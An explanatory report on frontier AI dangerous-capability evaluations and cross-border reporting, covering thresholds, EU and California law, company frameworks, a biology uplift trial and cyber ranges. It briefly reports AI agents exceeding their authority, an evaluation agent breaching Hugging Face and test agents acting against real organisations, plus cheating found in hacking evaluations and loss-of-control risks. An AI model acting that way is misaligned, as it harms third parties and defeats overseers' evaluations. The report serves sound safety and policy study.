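# Testing Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities and Misuse, and Reporting the Results Across Borders

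## What is tested, what is reported and why borders matter

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm or could do it unaided. The main worries are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that escape human control. Independent research groups and a few governments also run some of the tests. The results matter to people outside the company, such as a ministry preparing for an outbreak or a manufacturer whose software has a flaw that a model can exploit. Many of these people are in a different country from the model's developer, and there is no established way to get the results to them.

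### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The newest flagship model behind ChatGPT is one, but a program that only plays chess is not, however well it plays, because it isn't general-purpose. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could before.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, which the UK's AI Security Institute describes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The evaluator gives the model software tools and a target computer system with a "flag" hidden inside. The model passes if it finds the flag, and a program can score the attempt without a human judge. The stated conditions matter because a strong model will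 score low if the evaluator gives it poor tools.

These tests look for *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could cause or enable severe harm. A *capability threshold* is a level of such an ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a report become due. For example, a developer might decide to tighten access if people with no training in biology can use the model to complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons-related laboratory task that they fail without it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) suggests making thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Fixing thresholds in advance also guards against a company's incentive to play down a worrying result shortly before a launch.

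*Safeguards* are measures that limit misuse. They include filters that block requests for things like a nerve agent recipe, training a model to refuse, watching accounts for suspicious patterns, and restricting who may have an account. Testers often want to work without safeguards, because a refusal hides what the model could otherwise do. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give the US government's testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

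*Misuse risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm from people who use a model for harmful ends, given its safeguards and who has access to it. Two models can be equally capable, with identical scores on a hacking test, but pose very different misuse risks. For example, one might be available only to twenty vetted security firms, while anyone can download the other and run it at home, where its developer cannot monitor its use. A test score alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a release is safe.

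### Three kinds of report

"Reporting" can refer to the result of a test, a finding that someone misused a model, or an incident. The distinction matters because a procedure that suits one can be useless for another.

Suppose testing shows, six weeks before launch, that a developer's new model can break into a common type of industrial controller. The developer's staff, or an evaluator they gave access to the model, would know first. Nobody has been harmed yet, so there is some time to act, though how much depends on the launch date and on how well the company guards the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal addressed mainly to the US government, describes how to use that time. It adapts the process security researchers use for software flaws. Whoever finds the capability tells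 a central coordinator in confidence, the coordinator passes noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies that can act on them, and the public learns of it later. In one of its worked examples, government and developers use a newly found hacking ability to defend critical infrastructure.

A drawback of that arrangement is secrecy, some of which is hard to avoid with test results. Publishing a score alone may be harmless, but the prompts, tools and intermediate steps behind it can come close to instructions for misuse. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also warns that vague definitions may lead companies afraid of liability to flood the coordinator with trivial reports, and companies unsure of their legal protection to send none.

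A finding of misuse concerns what a person or group did with the model, such as writing fraudulent messages or planning a break-in. Where the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer is well placed to know first, because it holds the account and the logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of monitoring that companies use, from filters that screen requests and answers in real time, through slower programs that re-examine flagged conversations, to periodic reviews of stored logs. Misuse findings are usually more urgent than test results, because the user may be halfway through an attack, and someone who loses one account can open another with a competitor. The sensitive details are also different. They are names, payments and private conversations, and perhaps details of a police inquiry, so privacy can hinder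 sharing as much as security does.

An *incident* is an event in which a model caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, and a *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Neither requires a user with bad intentions. For example, a model that deletes a hospital's records while carrying out an innocent instruction has caused an incident. The developer may be the last to hear of such events because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, the signs are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications built on the model, and some harms come to light only when an affected person complains. They cite a 2025 analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Production incidents presumably include many ordinary service failures,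 so the figure is only a rough guide to how much harm automated monitoring misses.

If the harm is still spreading, a delay of hours matters. The laws that Sidhu and colleagues compare set reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. Incident reports vary more in sensitivity than the other two. A report may only embarrass the company, or it may describe a security hole that is still open in somebody's network.

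The categories also overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The breach was both part of a test and an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), two members of Congress responded within days with a bill that requires reporting only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Read literally, the bill's wording could exclude the breach that prompted it.

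### Who takes part

Developers hold most of the evidence at the start: the model, the test results and, for models they host themselves, the accounts and logs. They also stand to lose money from a bad result, which is the usual argument for involving outsiders.

Outside evaluators are research groups and firms that test models they did not build. One of the better known is METR, a US non-profit. These evaluators are independent, but before a release they can test only what the developer lets them access. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that they also lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

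Some governments have therefore set up their own institutes. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted above on how evaluations work. It says one advantage of being a state tester is access to secret information about who might attack and how. But it considers the science too young for any outside tester to certify a model as safe.

The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, as Edwards reports. Its position since then looks weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center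 for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a body with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so foreign governments that used to read its public findings can no longer do so. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

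Regulators can demand information from a developer and act on a refusal, whereas an institute such as UK AISI tests by agreement with the developer. The main regulator at the frontier is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The last group is the people and states that a model harms. They may have no contract with the developer or agreement with an institute, and they may not know that either had relevant information.

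### One model and three countries

A hypothetical case shows why borders matter. A developer in country A trains a model. Under a voluntary agreement, a government institute in country B tests the model before release and finds that it is good at breaking into control software used by many water utilities. The developer adds safeguards and releases the model worldwide. Four months later, someone bypasses the safeguards, and the pumps at a water utility in country C stop.

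Each party now has part of the information. B's institute knew that the model could do this, but its agreement with the developer forbids it to pass on the details, and it has never heard of this utility. The developer can see in its logs that an account kept asking about pump controllers. It closes the account and, if A's law requires it, tells the authorities in A. C has the broken pumps and the attacker's code, but may not suspect that an AI model was involved.

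With an early warning from B, the utilities in C could have taken the vulnerable controllers offline or repaired them. Sharing C's evidence would also help the developer find the gap in its safeguards and let B's institute learn whether its test had predicted a real attack. But C's regulator may have no power to make a company in A hand over anything.

Some reasons for keeping quiet are good. A detailed warning is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and it is more likely to leak as more governments receive it. A may regard C as a rival, and the developer has trade secrets. So telling everyone everything would be a bad rule, and the practical question is how little C needs to know to protect itself. Here, C might need only the type of controller and the advice to disconnect it, not how the model got in.

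### From summits to duties

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU reached an agreement on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England (UK government, 2023). The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes many of these risks as "inherently international in nature" and gives frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for testing, but it does not require anyone to report anything. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* does not list China among the signatories. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed separate voluntary commitments, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records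 that others had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text, which commits the companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds. They also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. The developer in country A could therefore keep all of these promises without telling country C anything.

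The United States went further for about a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of their red-team tests, including tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The department had 90 days to put this into force. The first companies were starting to report in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, though a spokesperson would not say which companies the rule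 covered. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). His own order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, but taking part is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Binding reporting duties have since come from the EU and US states, including California and New York.

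Testing and reporting a frontier model follows a rough order. The first steps are to choose which models and harms to assess, measure the dangerous capabilities, and estimate the misuse risk, taking safeguards and access into account. The next is to judge whether the result is credible, which depends partly on who does the testing and what access foreign testers get. The evaluators then write up their work so that others can check it. Once people are using the model, the remaining steps are to detect incidents and misuse, report them to the authorities named in law, and pass the reports to other countries. For that last step, there are proposals for an international duty to report.

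## Deciding which models and which harms to assess

Companies and researchers publish far more models than anyone could test thoroughly, so the first step is to pick out the few that might do serious harm. Laws and company policies select models by training compute, company size, what a model can do in tests, or a regulator's decision about a particular model.

### Compute and revenue

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial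 Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in President Biden's order. Developers can't argue for an exception to the California threshold, because it is part of the law's definition of a frontier model.

Training compute is a convenient trigger for assessment because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run. Nobody has to run a dangerous test, and two auditors with the same records should get roughly the same answer.

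Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of a model's ability over time. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A developer could then match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in three years and 6 × 10²⁴ in four, which is below both thresholds. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above the thresholds, including some that are unremarkable by then. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year and cover a growing number of ordinary ones.

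Developers also make models more capable after the main training run. One method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. These runs can be big. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions "large" ones for future versions of an existing model. Both laws count such later training towards the total, but neither counts what happens in use, such as giving the model software tools, letting it work on a problem for a day instead of a minute, or running many copies together. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, at a fraction of the cost of training the larger one.

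The EU can change its threshold faster than California can. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself, whereas most changes to the Act require the full legislative procedure. In California, the legislature would have to amend the statute, with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology.

Company size plays a secondary part. California sets a threshold of $500 million in gross revenue for the previous calendar year, including affiliates, but applies it only to developers that already exceed the compute threshold. All of those developers have some duties, and those above the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares start-ups the cost of a compliance department. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train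 the world's strongest model before it sold anything. Low revenue doesn't make a model safer, though it may be a sign that few people use it.

### Capability and designation

A model's capabilities are much closer to what matters. But using them to decide which models to test is circular, since someone has to run expensive tests to learn whether the model needs expensive tests. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign as one way to show they comply with the AI Act, avoids this problem by testing in two stages. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories run light, mostly automated evaluations at points set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or before more people get access. If the results are worrying, a fuller assessment follows.

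Compute and revenue determine which companies are covered, but the companies set their own capability thresholds. Neither law specifies how much hacking or laboratory skill is too much. The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes both provisions alongside twelve companies' own policies, nine of which had capability thresholds.

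The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, evaluation results and number of users. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for AI agents. California's law gives regulators no equivalent power to designate models.

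Letting a regulator consider all the relevant evidence should lead to fewer obvious mistakes than relying on a single number. But the regulator will be slower, companies will find its decisions harder to predict, and it can only designate models it knows about.

### Models still inside the company

Most legal duties start at or shortly before release. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, and recital 97 excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Code applies earlier, with light evaluations during development and a safety framework that must be ready at least two weeks before launch. It is doubtful how much of this applies to a model that is never launched.

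SB 53 applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must also assess the risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The public still learns nothing about a specific model until its release.

A model can do damage before it is released, as the Hugging Face breach showed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that breach as a sign of growing risk from increasingly capable systems. A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can also use the model before launch. Some companies now voluntarily report on unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an overall assessment of many models, has a section on how it treats unreleased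 ones.

### From a harm to something testable

A question like "Could this model help with cybercrime?" is too vague to test, so evaluators start from a *threat scenario*, which names an actor, a goal, the steps to reach it, and the step where a model would help.

Suppose a gang of four people with ordinary computer skills wants to extort money from a hospital chain. They must get into a staff account, move from there to the main servers, lock the records and negotiate a ransom. They already know how to trick employees into giving up passwords, but they can't find a flaw in the well-protected server software. To assess whether a model would help them, evaluators need to test whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software of that type. They would learn almost nothing about this scenario from testing whether the model writes persuasive emails, however alarming the emails are.

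Google DeepMind derives its thresholds in much this way. METR reports that the company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for them. According to the same METR comparison, Meta works back from outcomes that each involve a different actor: a small cell with low or moderate skills making a known weapon, a well-resourced expert group, and a group trying to develop something new. A model that greatly improves the first group's chances of success may be useless to the last, whose members know more than it does.

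The actor in a scenario can be the model itself. For Astra, OpenAI planned for malicious users and for harmful actions by the model that nobody had authorised. The Hugging Face case is the obvious precedent for such actions, and a scenario that began with a criminal would have missed it. Since people only write down scenarios they can imagine, the Code also requires open-ended testing for abilities that nobody predicted.

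### Two legal lists of harms

The Code and SB 53 both name harms that developers must consider. They overlap less than their headings suggest.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Computer attacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems | A cyberattack by the model without meaningful human oversight |
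| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Not listed |
| Other crimes | Not listed separately | Unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person |
| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over 1 billion dollars in property damage or loss, from a single incident |

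The wording of California's definition matters more than the numbers in it. A thousand separate frauds of two million dollars each would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because no single incident exceeds a billion dollars. A hacker who closely directs a model through an attack on a power grid may fall outside the cyber clause because a human is supervising the model, whereas the same hacker is a central case under the Code.

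The Code's list is also only a minimum. Signatories must look for other systemic risks, using sources such as past incidents and expert advice. This is more thorough but less predictable, because two companies could reasonably end up with different lists.

Companies' own lists are different again. In METR's comparison, the most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has no category for manipulation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the two legal regimes.

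### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model reaches *High* when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches *Critical* when it introduces a new kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human intervention, *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it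 could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI designated Critical, about seven months after the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get full control from an ordinary account.

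That is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. It is less clear whether it meets the first condition as written, because the condition requires "many" critical systems and the post's examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI says in its summary that Astra can do this across many systems, but outsiders have to trust that claim. Any error would be on the side of caution.

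Crossing the threshold didn't block the release. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A company can also change a threshold it set in advance. OpenAI had started to rewrite its framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

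### Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on who a model could help and what it could help them do. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team working on new weapons could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

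Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the public test report released with the model in September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The CB-2 judgement needs more proof, because Anthropic has to argue that the model falls short of the threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic assumes without claiming certainty that its recent models meet the threshold and applies the safeguards, so a mistake would do fairly little harm.

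That argument relies on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept it below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists these weaknesses: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration about technical matters, and mistakes that take expertise to notice. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with Mythos gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which represents a world-leading specialist.

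One result, however, suggests that models can already replace some expertise. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists worked with Mythos in teams, some with a plant disease specialist and some without. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This doesn't show that Mythos had reached CB-2, because the exercise included only five biologists and the specialists were not world leaders. But Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty". It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its recent public models, so the difference between the two labels matters less than it might seem.

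The labels don't carry over from one company to another either. OpenAI's High level for biology also concerns beginners and known weapons, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021. A model could reach that level simply because tools in general have improved since then. Anthropic's August report also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

### An invented model under the line

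Heron is a hypothetical model. Its developer used 7 × 10²⁴ operations in the main training run and 1 × 10²⁴ in later reinforcement learning. The company has revenue of 90 million dollars and 300 business customers in the EU. Heron is mediocre at biology, but with the right software tools and a day to run, it finds unknown flaws in several well-protected systems.

Heron's total of 8 × 10²⁴ operations is a fifth below the EU threshold, so the model is not presumed to pose systemic risk. The total is also less than a twelfth of California's threshold. SB 53's revenue threshold is irrelevant because Heron is not a frontier model under that law, and it would not become one even if a trillion-dollar company bought its developer. The tools and the day of running time make Heron dangerous, but they don't count toward either compute threshold.

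A capability threshold could cover Heron, if its developer has one. Heron might well be Critical under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's CB thresholds would not cover it because they concern chemistry and biology. The developer may have no threshold, since it is not required to adopt either the Code's tiers or SB 53's framework.

The Commission could still designate Heron. Its autonomy and use of tools count in favour, and its abilities could be enough even though its 300 business customers are far short of the 10,000 at which Annex XIII presumes a wide reach. But the Commission would need evidence, perhaps from its scientific panel or an outside evaluator, and Heron would be on sale while the Commission gathered it. No authority would have learned of Heron through any of these triggers in the months before release, when the developer was using it only internally.

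Lowering the EU compute threshold to 10²⁴ would cover Heron, but it would also impose the full set of duties on the developers of many harmless models. It would probably be better for regulators to use a low threshold to decide which developers must run an inexpensive cyber test, and then use the results to decide which of them must do more. This would work only if the test were good enough to detect what Heron can do with its tools and its day of running time.

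## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Heron, the invented model that falls below both compute thresholds, is dangerous only when it has the right software tools and a day to work. Testers who gave it neither would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Evaluators can make that kind of mistake at every stage of an evaluation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a government institute tests Heron against the hospital scenario by checking only whether it can find a flaw in well-protected server software, the one step the gang can't manage alone. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this a *bottleneck assessment*. If Heron can't find the flaw, the gang still can't carry out the attack, however much it uses the model. But this holds only if the experts picked the right bottleneck. If the gang could buy a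 working break-in tool from another criminal, it might still be able to attack the hospital even though Heron failed the test.

The institute then builds tasks, say 20 servers that resemble a hospital's, each with a different flaw and a flag behind it. It uses unpublished flaws, since Heron's training data may describe the known ones. It mixes easy and hard tasks, because a test on which every model scores 100 per cent doesn't show which is more capable. The servers run several kinds of software. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area doesn't mean the model will score low in the others.

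The institute needs human baselines to interpret the scores. Experts' times on the same tasks show how hard the tasks are. Results from volunteers with ordinary computer skills, working without Heron, show what the gang could manage alone. The institute can then estimate *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. Baselines are expensive, and UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of short hacking tests and used estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

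The institute's staff then try to bring out Heron's full ability, a step called *elicitation*. They rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar problems and get around its refusals. They also build *scaffolding*, software that lets the model run programs, manage files and try again after an error. They do all this on practice tasks separate from the 20 real ones, because fitting Heron to the test would overstate its ability.

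Computing time is part of elicitation too. Evaluators usually limit it by counting *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that UK AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours. Without the limit, it always solved the sixth as well. UK AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. The low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but to decide whether Heron is dangerous, the institute should allow as many tokens as a real gang could afford.

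The institute runs Heron several times on each task, because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. The institute also needs a well-sealed network for these tests. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation.

Scoring is easy when the model has to find a flag. Written answers need a marking scheme, which experts usually write and another AI model usually applies. The institute checks that model's marks against those of human experts. Staff should still read some of the logs, at least to check for cheating, which UK AISI found in all of its hacking evaluations.

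Finally, the institute compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand, such as Heron solving more than a quarter of the tasks. If Heron solves nine of the 20, it has crossed the threshold. If it solves none, the institute still has to argue that better tools or more time would not have changed the result. This is why developers sometimes reach only a weaker conclusion, as OpenAI did when it first announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

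### Four kinds of test

The Heron evaluation uses *agent tasks*, in which the model acts by itself on a computer system. Evaluators also use question sets, expert red teaming and controlled trials with people.

A question set is the cheapest kind of test. The model answers hundreds of questions about a subject such as virology, and a program marks the answers. In 2024 the AI Security Institute planned to start with automated tests like this, which take a few days to run, and to go further only if the results were surprising or worrying. A standard round, with hand-made elicitation and some expert testing, would take one or two weeks, and the most thorough round several weeks. The plan saves a lot of money, but it fails if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability. The institute called it an open question how far the quick results could replace the slow ones.

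Question sets are most useful for comparing models. If a new model consistently scores lower than an older one that was safe to release without safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum considers that enough evidence that the new one is acceptable too. This can't work for the strongest model available, since there is nothing stronger to compare it with. The comparison can also mislead when the older model was safe only because of its safeguards. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's hacking tasks about four months after Opus came out. GLM-5.2 would be as safe as Opus 4.6 only if its safeguards were as good, and a person who runs a model at home can remove many of them.

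In expert red teaming, specialists work with the model directly. They may follow the steps of a planned crime, or start from an open goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. They can find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. But their time is expensive, and they usually try each scenario only once, so they can show that a danger exists much more easily than they can rule one out.

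In a controlled trial, evaluators randomly assign people to work with or without the model. This measures uplift directly, while with the other methods evaluators have to infer it from what the model does.

| | Cost | Realism | What a poor result can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | A few days, mostly automated | Low, because real users don't ask neat exam questions | That the model is as able as a stronger one already tested |
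| Expert red teaming | Days or weeks of specialists' time | Fairly high, but for few scenarios | Very little, if the experts try each scenario once |
| Agent tasks in simulated networks | Months to build a hard network, then up to hundreds of dollars per run | High for attacks by the model itself, lower if nobody defends the network | A high success rate on similar networks with similar tools |
| Controlled trials | Weeks or months, with many paid participants | Highest for help given to people | A large uplift for similar people using the same models |

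### Novices in a laboratory

By December 2025, some models were beating PhD-level researchers in tests of scientific knowledge, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. They may still be unable to help a beginner at a laboratory bench, where much depends on steady hands and on seeing when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help beginners with this work.

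Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received the goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

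The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. More people in the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though that gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

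Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models made a participant 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore plausibly have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

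The trial was too small for the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

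The null result is evidence against a very large benefit, such as a fivefold increase, for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It also shows that a model's exam scores can be a poor guide to how much it helps in practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial is poor evidence about later models. The newest ones it included were GPT-5, which arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in the final week. Some of the problems that held participants back are the kind developers tend to reduce. The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues point to newer specialised tools that make fewer such errors. Manual skill may be harder to teach through text, so better models could help a lot with assembling DNA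 but less with keeping cells alive. Users may also learn to ask better questions than the participants, who had four hours of training.

The trial also didn't cover the whole path to a weapon, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. Finding out whether a model released in late 2026 helps beginners requires a trial with that model. The crop exercise in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 used a newer model, but its participants were five biologists, so it can't show whether the model helps beginners.

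### From a weak network to a hardened one

Cyberattacks are easier to test realistically, because evaluators can let the model carry out the whole attack. UK AISI does this on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

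In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI reported that a version saved later in the model's development had finished the range in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten.

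This network has no security team and little defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A failure can be just as hard to interpret. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, a second range built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not good evidence of a weakness in attacking industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

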